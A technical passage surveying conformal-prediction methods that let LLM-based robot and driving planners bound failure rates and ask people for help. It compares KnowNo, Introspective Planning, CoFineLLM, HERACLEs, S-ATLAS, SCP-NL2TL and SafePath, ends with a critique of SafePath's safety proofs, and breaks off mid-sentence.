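Another approach is to compare planners at every help rate. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measures how the success rate changes as a planner asks for more help, and summarises the curve in one number. The paper's own method, a small network trained on past successes and failures, scored 0.534 on kitchen tasks and 0.732 on tabletop tasks. KnowNo's confidence in its top option scored 0.395 and 0.351. So KnowNo's confidence is a mediocre guide to which tasks need help, even though its bound holds. However, the network's scores are not calibrated and have no bound.

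### Better reasoning before calibration

Poor confidence scores lead to large prediction sets, so a planner that reasons better before assigning the scores should ask for help less often at the same α. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) tests this idea.

The method starts with a collection of 400 worked examples. For each one, the language model is given an instruction, the possible options and a person's labels of which are valid, and it writes an explanation of why those options are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the software retrieves the three most similar examples and adds them to the prompt. The model then reasons about the new case before assigning confidences to the options. The remaining steps are the same as in KnowNo.

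Liang and colleagues also argue that success and help rates together miss important errors. If the user asks for a soda and the set contains Coke, Sprite and an apple, the robot asks a foolish question, but it counts as a good one in both rates. A lucky guess also counts as a success. In one of Ren and colleagues' kitchen scenarios, the user said "Put the soda in the drawer" with a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers to choose from. KnowNo's set held only one of the four combinations, the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the user wanted.

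The table gives results for GPT-4 Turbo on 200 test tasks, many involving safety, with a target of 85%. The over-ask rate is the share of unambiguous tasks in which the planner asks. The over-step rate is the share of the planner's confident choices that are wrong or overconfident. A set is exact if it contains all valid options and no others. In the two "direct" rows, the model names the valid options itself, without conformal prediction.

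| Planner | Success (%) | Help (%) | Over-ask (%) | Over-step (%) | Exact sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 | 37.5 |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 58.0 |
| Direct, no introspection | 82.5 | 63.0 | 3.8 | 36.2 | 73.5 |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 93.0 |

Introspection cut KnowNo's help rate by 14.5 percentage points and eliminated nearly all needless questions about clear instructions. The gain was larger with the weaker GPT-3.5, where the help rate fell from 94.0% to 71.5% and the over-ask rate from 88.5% to 9.0%, with success close to 85% in both cases.

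In the last row, GPT-4 did far better when it named the valid options itself than when conformal prediction selected them with a threshold, even though both methods used the same worked examples. One likely reason is that the confidences must add up to 1. If three options are equally valid, each gets about a third, so the threshold has to be low enough to admit them, and it then admits wrong options in other cases. Liang and colleagues tried to avoid this by calibrating on whole sets of valid options, but the resulting sets were even more conservative.

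Direct prediction can also have a probabilistic guarantee, although they describe the choice as one between performance and a guarantee. It failed on 7 of 200 tasks. If those tasks are independent draws from the scenario distribution and nobody used them to tune the prompt, an exact binomial bound puts the true failure rate below about 7%, with 97.5% confidence. Direct prediction has no setting for caution, however, so a user who needs 99% success has to hope that the model is already good enough.

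### Training the model to leave fewer options

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, changes the confidences themselves. Ren and colleagues tried it on GPT-3 but gave up because the model overfitted even with thousands of examples. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, succeeded with Gemma3-1B, a small open model, by including the conformal threshold in the training objective.

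Let δ be the lowest confidence that passes the threshold, and let p be the model's confidence in its strongest wrong option. The training loss for one example is

−log(confidence in the correct action) + λ · s · max(p − δ, 0).

The first term is the usual one, which rewards confidence in the correct action. The second penalises wrong options in the set. The switch s is close to 1 when the correct action passes the threshold and close to 0 when it does not, so training first raises the correct action above the threshold and only then pushes the alternatives out. In the two-bowl example, with 0.52 on the plastic bowl, 0.38 on the metal one and δ = 0.35, the penalty is 0.03λ, and it vanishes once the metal bowl's score falls below 0.35. The threshold δ depends on the model, so the procedure recomputes it at regular intervals during training.

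Wang and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with rooms of six by six cells, where an agent turns, moves, and picks up or puts down objects. They trained on 4,000 missions and validated on 400, calibrating each mission on its worst step. With a 95% target, the untrained model kept all six actions at every step, so it reached 100% coverage by always asking for help. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the help rate to 12.7% of steps, and adding the penalty reduced it to 9.7%. The penalty also raised the share of missions completed without asking for help from 41.2% to 49.8%.

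The paper reports the second improvement as a 24% reduction in help, but most of the progress came from teaching the model the task. The penalty reduced help more when the target was looser. It cut the help rate from 3.7% to 1.0% at a target of 85%, but only from 14.4% to 13.3% at 96%. The advantage also held in 80 missions with new objects on a smaller grid, where help fell from 11.7% to 6% of steps.

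A developer who uses this method should calibrate the finished model on fresh missions, because the missions used to set δ have influenced its training. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

Passing some questions to another model can also reduce the number that people have to answer. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), a system that translates instructions into temporal logic, passes a question to a second language model when the first is uncertain, and to the user only if the second model doesn't resolve it. The second model's answers then need calibration too, since its errors weaken the bound in the same way as a person's errors.

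### When the model does not reveal its probabilities

KnowNo needs the probability of each letter, which can restrict the choice of model because many commercial models return only text. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to describe the predicted results of movements, but used the older Gemini 2.0 Flash to choose between them because its interface provides the token probabilities they needed for a comparison.

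The simplest substitute is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The bound still holds, but Yuan and colleagues found that the model's stated confidence was far too high. Asking the model to reason step by step first often made it underconfident instead, so that it asked for help in nearly 100% of cases.

Their remedy was to split the question. Told to put a block in "my dominant-hand side hole", the model first lists what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then rates every option under each meaning. The confidence in an option y is

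P(y) = Σ P(y given the meaning) × P(the meaning).

This forces the model to account for the possibility that the user is left-handed, even if all the available movements lead to the right-hand hole. In tests with 80 calibration and 40 test scenarios, it gave the best balance between coverage and the number of questions asked. However, it requires three queries per decision, and 40 test scenarios are too few to distinguish 85% coverage from 80%.

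The other substitute is repetition. The software asks the same question many times and uses the share of runs in which an answer appears as the confidence in it. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, calculate that estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence can take

(1.96 / (2 × 0.01))² = 9,604

samples. Conformal prediction depends only on how the scores rank, however, so a rough estimate will do, and they suggest about 30 samples. For a planner calibrated on 400 scenarios, that still means 12,000 queries before the robot moves, and 30 for every decision afterwards.

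Thirty samples allow only 31 different frequencies, so many options tie. A set must include all tied options or none of them, which can make the sets larger. Su and colleagues break ties with two further measures: how scattered the answers to the question are, and how close each answer is in meaning to the most common one. On trivia questions with a 25% error level, their sets averaged 1.43 answers, compared with 1.59 for standard conformal prediction with token probabilities. On a harder set of web questions with a 35% error level, their sets averaged 5.33 answers, compared with 4.61 for the standard method. Working without token probabilities therefore doesn't necessarily make the sets larger, though question answering is only indirect evidence about robot planning.

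A correct answer that never appears in the samples is a more serious problem. Su and colleagues give it an infinite score. If this happens in more than about a fraction α of the calibration cases, the threshold is also infinite, and no selection from the sampled answers can reach the target. Ren and colleagues had the same problem when they varied the prompt 20 times per decision. In some scenarios the model never chose the correct option, and beyond a certain point asking for more help no longer improved the success rate.

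*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) uses the label "Everything Else" for all answers the model has not yet produced, which serves the same purpose as KnowNo's fifth option. The method also decides how to divide a fixed number of model queries among the questions, since each further query may produce the missing answer. When a robot's prediction set includes "Everything Else", the robot has to ask a person for help again, so the planner needs either more model queries or more human help.

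## Guarantees for whole missions with many steps or several robots

KnowNo's kitchen robot made one decision per task. A robot that clears a table makes one for every object, and a single wrong one can spoil the mission. Suppose that at each step the prediction set contains the correct action in 95% of cases, and that the mission has twenty steps. If misses at different steps are independent, the probability that all twenty sets contain the correct action is

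0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

The steps need not be independent. If all the misses fall in the same 5% of missions, perhaps because one user gives confusing instructions, the other 95% go well. If every mission has exactly one miss, equally likely at each of the 20 steps, no mission goes well, even though each step still has 95% coverage. The union bound holds for any kind of dependence and adds up the error levels of the steps. The sum here is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the bound only guarantees a failure probability of at most 100%.

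To reach 95% for the whole mission with a union bound, a developer must set the error level at 0.25% per step. With 400 calibration missions and a separate threshold for each step, k = ⌈401 × 0.9975⌉ = 400, so each threshold is the highest of 400 scores. One unusual calibration case can therefore raise a step's threshold enough to fill the sets at that step with wrong options.

The robot's choices also affect what it faces next. If it puts a cup on the wrong shelf, the next prompt describes a kitchen with the cup there. Ren and colleagues point out that the steps of a mission are therefore not the independent draws from one source that the usual proof requires. Their remedy, sequence-level calibration, treats each whole mission as a single case.

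### One score for a whole mission

1. Collect N past missions and have a person mark the correct action at each step. Each prompt describes the situation after the robot has taken all the earlier actions correctly.
2. Give each mission the nonconformity score of its worst step, which is one minus the lowest confidence the model gave to any of the correct actions.
3. Take the k-th smallest of the N mission scores as the threshold q, with k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before.
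4. In a new mission, use q at every step, and keep each option for which one minus the confidence is at most q.

If the model assigns confidences of 0.97, 0.62 and 0.88 to the correct actions in a three-step mission, the mission's score is 0.38, which is one minus the lowest confidence. A threshold of 0.38 or more includes all three correct actions, and any lower threshold excludes at least the second.

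A mission's score is the highest of its step scores, so it is at most q exactly when the correct action is in the prediction set at every step. The missions are exchangeable, even though the steps within them are not, so the new mission's score is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores. It is therefore at most q with probability at least 1 − α. The robot can build each set when it reaches that step, because q does not depend on anything that happens later.

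The adjustment for a single calibration set also applies when the set contains missions instead of single decisions. Ren and colleagues again used 99% confidence, this time with 400 missions. Labelling them took about four hours, compared with an hour and a half for 400 single decisions.

With sequence-level calibration, 95% coverage of a twenty-step mission still requires 0.95^(1/20), or 99.74%, coverage at each step if the steps are independent and equally hard. The union bound requires almost the same. The advantage of sequence-level calibration is that the threshold q rests on more data. With 400 missions, q is the 381st smallest score, so no single odd case can set it. q can also be lower when hard steps cluster in the same missions, because a mission with five hard steps counts as only one failure.

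The bound still averages over all missions, long and short. Suppose half of a robot's missions have two steps and half have twenty, and each step independently misses 0.5% of the time. Coverage is 99.0% for the short missions and 90.5% for the long ones. The average is just under 95%, but a user who mostly assigns long missions will see nearly twice the average failure rate.

### After a wrong action

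All the calibration missions follow correct actions, but a deployed robot may make a mistake and reach a situation that none of them contains. The proof still holds because it does not require the sets to be correct after a mistake.

To see why, we can compare the real robot with a hypothetical one that starts the same mission and always takes the correct action. The hypothetical robot's run is exchangeable with the calibration missions, so with probability at least 1 − α, every correct action along its path passes the threshold. When this happens, the real robot follows the same path. Both start with the same prompt, and the real robot's first set contains the correct action, so it takes that action, either on its own or after a person picks it. Both then face the same second prompt, and so on to the end. In the remaining cases, at most a fraction α, the real robot reaches a step where the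 set omits the correct action. The bound already counts that mission as a failure, so later errors in it don't affect the bound.

A wrong answer from the person also takes the robot off the path. If the person answers at most a fraction h of requests wrongly, the guaranteed success rate falls by up to h times the average number of requests per mission.

When a mission's steps can be done in several orders, the correct plans form a tree. A robot sorting an egg, a pear and a donut, for example, may start with any of them. Calibration follows one branch of this tree, taking the acceptable action with the highest confidence at each step. In use, the person has to stay on that branch, so Ren and colleagues show the options in order of confidence and ask for the highest acceptable one. If the person picks another acceptable option, the task is still being done correctly, but the robot is on a branch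 that the calibration did not cover.

### The sorting trial

Ren and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food. Each mission used three items from a collection of 28, and the robot had to put those the user liked on a blue plate and the others on a green one. The prompt listed only some of the user's likes and dislikes. The simulated user generally preferred healthy food but disliked cheese, which the prompt did not mention, so even a sensible guess could be wrong. The target was 75%, and KnowNo and Simple Set each had 50 runs. Ren and colleagues set Simple Set's level so that it would make as many planning errors as KnowNo in simulation.

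| Planner | Plan success (%) | Task success (%) | Average set size | Steps with help (%) | Missions with help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 1.72 | 58 | 92 |
| Simple Set | 76 | 72 | 2.04 | 72 | 100 |
| Top option, no help | 41 | 38 | – | 0 | 0 |

The plan success rate of 76% is very close to the target, but 50 runs are weak evidence because the 95% confidence interval for 38 successes is about 62% to 87%. The task success rate, which the guarantee does not cover, was lower by one run.

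The chance that a robot needs help at least once grows with the number of steps, as does the chance of an error. If a robot asks for help at 58% of steps and the steps are independent, it gets through a three-step mission without asking about 7% of the time (0.42³). The observed share of missions without a request was 8%. Under the same assumption, a robot that asked at only 10% of steps would still need help in 88% of twenty-step missions. A robot that asks at 58% of steps makes about 1.7 requests per three-step mission, so a person who answered one request in ten wrongly could lower the guaranteed success rate from 75% to about 58%.

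Some of this help was unavoidable, because nobody can tell whether a stranger likes cheese from a few examples of other foods. Still, a mission-level guarantee can leave the robot little independence. In this trial, the target allowed one mission in four to fail, but the robot finished only four missions in fifty without asking a question.

### Letting a temporal-logic planner order the sub-tasks

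A language model with a long mission has to keep track of what it has done, what remains and what must wait. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, give that work to a conventional planner. Their system, HERACLEs, takes a mission written in linear temporal logic, but each item in the formula is a sub-task in plain English. One of their examples is

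◇ pen ∧ (¬ pen U (drink ∨ apple)).

"Pen" stands for "deliver the pen to D", while "drink" and "apple" stand for delivering a drink or an apple to E. The diamond means "eventually", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The robot must eventually deliver the pen, but not before it has delivered a drink or an apple. Taking the apple to E and then the pen to D satisfies the formula, but delivering the pen first violates it, even if the robot does everything else correctly.

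Software converts the formula into a graph whose nodes are the stages of the mission. For this formula, three stages are enough: nothing delivered, drink or apple delivered, and pen delivered. At each stage, the symbolic planner chooses a sub-task that brings the mission closer to completion and lists the sub-tasks the robot must not complete in the meantime, such as delivering the pen. The language model then plans the sub-task by choosing one action at a time from a fixed list. In the experiments, the list had 17 actions, such as going to a location or opening a container. HERACLEs accepts only formulas without the "always" operator, so that a finite plan can satisfy them.

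If the prediction set contains more than one action, the robot first requests a different sub-task from the symbolic planner. For example, if the robot has to deliver a drink and two locations remain possible, the planner can assign it the delivery of an apple instead, which serves the mission just as well. The robot asks the user only if no alternative sub-task remains. This happened in a simulated mission that called for two drinks at the same place. Water and Coke both qualified, the planner had no other sub-task to assign, and a person had to choose.

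HERACLEs uses sequence-level calibration over all the actions of all the sub-tasks, so its guarantee covers the entire mission. It completes at least a fraction 1 − α of new missions, provided that the missions are feasible and come from the same source as the calibration missions, and that the user answers correctly. The symbolic planner must also be complete, meaning that it finds a suitable order of sub-tasks whenever one exists, and the robot's skills must work without error.

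Wang and colleagues tested the system on 111 delivery missions, 71 of which had four to six sub-tasks. KnowNo received the same missions written out in English.

| Language model | Target (%) | HERACLEs: success (%) | HERACLEs: help (%) | KnowNo: help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B | 90 | 93.3 | 9 | 81 |
| Llama 2-13B | 95 | 97.2 | 12 | 87 |
| Llama 3-8B | 90 | 91.0 | 20 | 67 |
| Llama 3-8B | 95 | 98.1 | 24 | 71 |

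Another experiment suggests why the difference is so large. The mission was to deliver four objects in any order, with a 90% target. When the formula listed four separate sub-tasks, the help rate was 10%. It rose to 35% when two of the deliveries formed one sub-task, to 50% with three, and to 85% with all four. In the last version the symbolic planner has no sub-tasks to order, so HERACLEs works like KnowNo.

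The reduction in help therefore comes from breaking the mission into small pieces, and a person did much of that work by writing the formula. The formula is easier to write when it uses sub-tasks in plain English. One mission with four deliveries and an ordering rule needed four basic statements, compared with 16 when the formula described the robot's positions and grasps directly. Still, the help rates do not account for the effort of writing the formula or the risk of getting it wrong.

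A more accurate language model can ask for help more often. When HERACLEs was not allowed to ask for help, it produced correct plans in 89.7% of missions with Llama 3-8B and 81.3% with Llama 2-13B. When help was allowed and the target was 90%, Llama 3-8B asked more than twice as often as Llama 2-13B, although it was already close to the target without help. This is probably because it gave low confidence to correct actions in some calibration missions, which loosened the threshold for all the other missions.

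The success rates support the marginal guarantee, because they are averages over 100 repetitions and each test mission had its own calibration set of 20 missions. But if a user had only one set of 20 missions and a 95% target, the threshold would be the highest of the 20 scores, and the chance that its true coverage was below 90% would be 0.9^20, or about 12%.

### Robots that decide in turn

The number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot can choose among 28 actions, two robots have 28² = 784 joint options and fifteen have 28^15, or about 5 × 10^21. Conformal prediction needs a confidence score for every option, so a planner that treated a team of fifteen as one large robot could never finish the first step.

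Asking the language model for a short list of joint actions, as KnowNo does for one robot, doesn't solve the problem. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) had GPT-3.5 suggest four joint actions at each step. The list contained a valid one in 95% of steps for one robot, 85% for two, 48% for three and 20% for ten. With three robots, lists of six, eight or ten suggestions contained a valid one in at most 52% of steps.

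In S-ATLAS, the robots choose one after another. The prompt for each robot contains the mission, all past actions, and the actions its teammates have already chosen in the current round. Each robot picks from 28 actions, so a round with fifteen robots takes 15 × 28 = 420 confidence queries. Each robot has its own prediction set, so the user can see which robot is uncertain and about what.

The team-wide bound holds because the robots take turns, which makes a mission with N robots and H rounds a single sequence of N × H decisions. The mission's score is the worst score of any correct decision in the sequence, and one threshold applies to every decision. The rest of the proof is the same as for one robot, and it guarantees that the whole team's plan is correct in at least a fraction 1 − α of missions.

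A larger team needs a looser threshold. Fifteen robots make 150 decisions over ten rounds. If these decisions were independent and equally hard, 95% coverage of the mission would require 99.97% coverage at each decision. The number of options grows only in proportion to the size of the team, but the number of chances to make a mistake grows at the same rate.

S-ATLAS met its targets in 110 simulated household missions with one, three, ten or fifteen robots. With GPT-3.5 and a 90% target, it produced correct plans in 94.6% of missions and asked for help with 4.4% of decisions. With a 95% target, these rates rose to 96.6% and 8.1%. With Llama 2-7B, it asked for help with 25% of decisions at the lower target and 40% at the higher one. Even at 4.4%, a mission with 100 decisions would average between four and five requests for help. As with HERACLEs, the success rates are averages over many small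 calibration sets, here of 30 missions each.

The experiments compare S-ATLAS with a joint planner for two robots, a case where joint planning was feasible. For a 90% target, the help rate with Llama 2-7B was 29% for S-ATLAS and 88% for the joint planner. With Llama 3-8B, it was 8% and 30%. Planning took three to four minutes with S-ATLAS and 23 to 24 minutes with the joint planner. The help rates may not be directly comparable, because S-ATLAS makes two decisions for each decision the joint planner makes. Doubling the S-ATLAS rates to allow for this gives at most 58% and 16%, still well below the joint planner's rates.

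Before asking a person for help, S-ATLAS can have the robots choose again in a different order. In one mission with a bottle inside a closed fridge, robot 1's set contained both going to the bottle and going to the fridge. When robot 2 chose first, its set contained only the fridge. Wang and colleagues tried a new order in five cases, and it removed the uncertainty in two.

This feature weakens the guarantee more than the paper acknowledges. The proof allows for changing orders by assuming that the order also varies in the calibration missions. But in use, the robots change the order only when they are uncertain, and they keep the order that makes them certain. This can replace a set of two options that includes the correct one with a single wrong option. If the sets from each of two orders omit the correct option in at most a fraction α of missions, choosing between the orders after computing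 the sets could raise that fraction to as much as 2α. The measured success rates do not show the size of this effect, because the robots in those tests asked a person for help without first trying another order. HERACLEs may have a similar problem, because it replaces a sub-task when the language model is uncertain.

### When the formula itself may be wrong

HERACLEs starts from a correct temporal logic formula, but most people who give orders to robots can't write one. If a language model translates their instructions into a formula, the planner may correctly follow a formula that doesn't match the instructions.

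*ConformalNL2LTL* uses conformal prediction to bound this risk. The system builds the formula piece by piece by asking a language model a series of open-ended questions. One wrong piece makes the whole formula wrong, so the guarantee has to cover the whole series of answers, as it would for a mission with many steps. The paper's theorem gives a lower bound on the share of new instructions for which the finished formula is correct. GPT-4o answers the questions, with DeepSeek v3 as the backup model.

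Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, leave an existing translator unchanged and instead add a check that either accepts or withholds each formula it produces. They count a formula as correct if a program finds it equivalent to the benchmark's reference formula, even if the two are written differently. For example, "not (a or b)" is equivalent to "not a and not b".

Errors in a formula can be hard to spot by eye. Suppose the instruction is that whenever the door opens, the light must be on from 3 to 12 seconds later. A wrong formula might require that, between seconds 3 and 12 of the mission, the light is on if the door is open. This formula contains the same objects and numbers as the instruction, but it requires nothing after second 12.

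The check combines two scores. To produce the first, a language model translates the formula back into English, and another model rates from 0 to 100 how well the result matches the original instruction in logic, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. In one real case with an error like the one above, the ratings were 95, 70, 40 and 68, which average about 68 and give a score of 0.32. To produce the second, the translator translates the instruction five times. If four of the five formulas are equivalent, the score is 0.2. The system accepts or rejects the formula based on the average of the two scores.

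The threshold limits a different event from coverage, namely that the system accepts a formula and the formula is wrong. Wang and colleagues choose the loosest threshold for which

(number of wrong formulas accepted in calibration + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 200 and α = 0.1, the system may accept at most 19 wrong formulas from the calibration set. Suppose each of the 201 cases, the 200 calibration cases and the new one, is treated in turn as the new case, with the other 200 used for calibration. A wrong formula can be accepted only if it is among the 20 wrong formulas with the lowest scores, because the threshold admits at most 19 others. So at most 20 of the 201 cases can be both accepted and wrong. The real new case is equally likely to be any of the 201, so the probability that it is both accepted and wrong is at most 20/201, just under 10%.

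The table shows averages over 100 random splits of the data into calibration and test cases. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time intervals to linear temporal logic, and SpaTiaL adds spatial relations such as "inside". GPT-5.2, with twenty examples in its prompt, translated into linear temporal logic and STL, and a fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B translated into SpaTiaL.

| Logic | Complexity | All translations: wrong (%) | Accepted and wrong, 5% limit | Accepted and wrong, 10% limit | Accepted and wrong, 20% limit |
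|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | Low | 64.9 | accepts none | accepts none | 18.6 |
| Linear temporal logic | Medium | 50.3 | accepts none | 7.7 | 19.0 |
| Linear temporal logic | High | 50.3 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| STL | Low | 42.3 | accepts none | 6.9 | 19.0 |
| STL | Medium | 43.4 | 4.6 | 9.7 | 19.2 |
| STL | High | 55.1 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 18.4 |
| SpaTiaL | Low | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
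| SpaTiaL | Medium | 14.9 | 4.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| SpaTiaL | High | 30.9 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 19.0 |

All the averages stay within their limits. An ordinary conformal threshold on the same scores does not control this risk, because a threshold that passes about 95% of all formulas also passes most of the wrong ones. At a 5% error level, it let through wrong formulas for 60.8% of the simplest instructions in linear temporal logic.

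The system accepts nothing when too many wrong formulas share the best score, because it must accept or withhold all formulas with the same score together. For the simplest instructions in linear temporal logic, even the smallest group contained about 36 errors in 200 cases, so no error limit below 18.4% is possible. Short instructions can be hard to check because they contain little besides the operators, and a misplaced "until" still translates back into plausible English.

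Some errors cannot be detected from the text alone. In the benchmark, 114 instructions appear more than once with conflicting reference formulas. Such an instruction has no single correct translation until someone knows what the user means, like "go to the chair" in a flat with three chairs.

### What the planner inherits

The 10% risk limit applies to all instructions, including those the system withholds, but the planner receives only the accepted formulas. The limit therefore does not guarantee that at least 90% of accepted formulas are correct. For STL, across all levels of complexity, the system accepted 34.7% of translations under a 10% limit. If its errors reached that limit, 29% (0.10/0.347) of the accepted formulas were wrong. For the most complex SpaTiaL instructions, the system withheld about 23%, and roughly 11% of the accepted formulas were wrong.

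The low acceptance rate in STL is mostly due to weak scores. About 47% of the translations were wrong, so within the same limit, 63% of all translations could have been accepted with a perfect score and 21% with random selection. The actual acceptance rate was about a third of the way from the random rate to the perfect one. A better translator would help much more than a better score. A small T5 model fine-tuned on this kind of task mistranslated only about 2% of cases, though part of its advantage probably comes from learning the benchmark's conventions, which GPT-5.2 had to learn from twenty examples.

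Once the planner has a formula, the failure probabilities add up:

P(mission fails) ≤ P(formula is wrong) + P(plan violates the formula).

If each term is at most 5%, the mission succeeds at least 90% of the time, whether or not the two kinds of failure are independent. This calculation applies only if the system produces a formula for every instruction. If the system can withhold a formula, the missions for which it does so don't take place. In the STL example, about 65 of 100 instructions would produce no plan and up to 10 would produce one for the wrong mission, so the planner would get the right formula for as few as 25.

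A conventional temporal-logic planner can reduce the second term to zero within its model of the world, which leaves translation as the main source of error. The robot translates an instruction once, so this error doesn't grow with the number of steps. Some wrong formulas are harmless. If the user wants an apple and a pen in any order and the formula demands the apple first, the robot still does what the user wanted. A mistake in a standing rule is more serious. For example, if engineers build a shield from a wrong formula, the shield enforces the wrong rule on every mission.

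## Choosing a driving trajectory: the SafePath guarantee and its proof

KnowNo asks a person to choose when several options remain, but there is rarely time for that in moving traffic. SafePath, a driving planner that Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea published in 2025, usually makes this choice itself. Doula and colleagues still claim the same kind of bound, that the path the car takes is safe with probability at least 1 − α. They argue first that the prediction set contains a safe path with that probability (Theorem 4.1), and then that the path chosen from the set is safe with the same probability (Theorem 4.2).

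### From a traffic scene to one path

A language model receives the scene as text: each road user's current and predicted position, the car's own speed and acceleration, its path over the last two seconds, and a goal such as "turn right". It writes four different trajectories, each with a short explanation. Each trajectory has six waypoints half a second apart and covers three seconds. The format comes from *GPT-Driver* (2023), which turned driving into a text-writing task by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. SafePath's first model is also a GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on nuScenes.

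In one of the prompt's worked examples, a cyclist is ahead of the car. The four candidates are slowing down slightly, moving half a metre to the right, stopping and waiting, and overtaking.

A second GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, receives the candidates as a multiple-choice question. As in KnowNo, the probability of each letter serves as the confidence in that option, and SafePath keeps the options whose confidence meets a conformal threshold. Doula and colleagues set the threshold using 5,000 frames (single moments from recorded drives) held out from the training data.

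If no path passes the threshold, a human takes over. If only one passes, the car drives it. If several pass, SafePath scores the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1 and hands over to a human if any score is below a limit δ. Otherwise, it chooses the path that would hit the smallest share of the road users in the scene, based on their predicted positions.

The similarity comes from Sentence-BERT, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With δ = 0.85, the value in the main experiments, SafePath never handed over to a human. With δ = 0.95 and α = 0.1, it handed over in 35% of cases.

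### Theorem 4.1: the set contains a safe path

The proof of Theorem 4.1 is the usual conformal argument, with "a safe path" in place of "the correct option". Calibration still needs one correct option per frame, and SafePath uses the path the human driver took. The recording car never hit anything, so any set that includes that path contains at least one collision-free path. The choice is cautious because a set without the recorded path may still contain another safe one.

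But the recorded path has to be on the list. In the coverage experiment, Doula and colleagues added it to the candidates. A car on the road can't do this, because the recorded path is what the driver did over the *next* three seconds. Without it, the second model divides its confidence among different options, so the new scores are no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores. There may also be no safe path to find. If g is the share of scenes in which none of the candidates is safe, then

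P(the set contains a safe path) ≤ 1 − g,

whatever α the developer chooses. On nuScenes g is probably small, since even a path picked at random from the set collided in only 0.37% of cases. It could be much larger in difficult traffic.

A developer could repair this step by calibrating on the lists the first model actually writes. Each scene's score would come from the safe candidate with the highest confidence, as KnowNo does for requests with several acceptable answers. Scenes without a safe candidate would need an extra option, like KnowNo's "an option not listed here", which sends the decision to a person.

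Coverage is poor even with the recorded path on the list. The paper reports deviations from the target, which the table converts into coverage. The set sizes come from an appendix test that used GPT-4o as the second model and produced the same five deviations as the main results. The last column shows how often a random selection of the same average size from five options would contain the recorded path.

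| α | Target coverage (%) | Measured coverage (%) | Average set size | Random selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 87 | 4.82 | 96 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 77 | 4.62 | 92 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 65 | 4.23 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 52 | 3.66 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 37 | 2.91 | 58 |

Coverage is below the target at every level, and the gap grows to 13 percentage points. With 5,000 independent calibration frames, chance would typically move coverage by less than one point. Frames from the same drive resemble each other, so 5,000 of them are equivalent to far fewer independent frames, but 13 points is still a large gap. It suggests that the calibration and test frames were not exchangeable, or that the software departed from the standard procedure.

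The filter also dropped the recorded path more often than a random filter would have. The second model may have been biased toward the candidates that the first model had written, which came with explanations. With Falcon-7B as the second model, the sets contained exactly four options at every α and covered the recorded path 80% of the time, the rate expected by chance. These results don't show that the sets lacked safe paths, but the probability in the proof comes only from the coverage of the recorded path.

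Doula and colleagues also report that SafePath reduces "planning uncertainty" by 77%. The figure matches a fall in set size from 4.42, the average for a rival conformal method at α = 0.1, to 1:

1 − 1/4.42 ≈ 0.77.

SafePath reduces the set size to 1 by choosing one path from the set. Choosing a path at random would reduce the size just as much, without adding any certainty that the path is safe. The main results table lists the set size of 1 beside a coverage of 87%, but that coverage seems to belong to the larger set before the choice, because the appendix figures match it.

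### Theorem 4.2: the chosen path is safe

Suppose Theorem 4.1 holds, so that the set contains a safe path in at least 90% of scenes. If the set has only one path, the chosen path is safe exactly when the set contains a safe path. But the scenes where the set contains no safe path can still be concentrated among those with single-path sets. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where a policy can look safe on average even though its decisions to operate are unsafe.

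The proof assumes that a human who takes over will act safely. KnowNo makes the same assumption, but here the human has less time to think.

The difficulty is in the remaining case, where several paths survive and SafePath picks one. According to the proof, at least one of them is safe and they are all similar, so the chosen one is safe too. This would follow if similar paths were always equally safe, but the embeddings measure similarity between texts, and a small edit to the text can change the path a lot. For example, changing a sideways coordinate from 1.5 to −1.5 adds one character and moves the car three metres, perhaps from one side of a cyclist to the other.

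The collision check doesn't fill the gap either, since it uses only the road users in the scene description and their predicted positions. Imagine a pedestrian behind a parked van, undetected by the car's sensors. One candidate trajectory passes the van at full speed and another slows down. Neither hits anything in the description, so they tie at zero predicted collisions. Their texts are alike, so SafePath doesn't call a human. Suppose 1,000 scenes divide as follows, with α = 0.1 and ties broken at random.

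| Contents of the set | Scenes | Chosen path is safe |
|---|---|---|
| No safe path | 100 | 0 |
| One path, which is safe | 300 | 300 |
| One safe and one unsafe path, tied | 600 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 |

The set contains a safe path in 90% of scenes, as Theorem 4.1 requires, but the car drives a safe path in only 60%, so Theorem 4.2 is false as stated. If the software instead breaks ties by taking the first path on the list, and that path is always the faster one, the share falls to 30%. If all 900 sets had two tied paths, the share could be zero.

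KnowNo avoids the problem because a person who knows the right answer chooses from the set. SafePath replaces that person with an automatic rule but keeps the person's error rate of zero. With a rule that can err, the bound is

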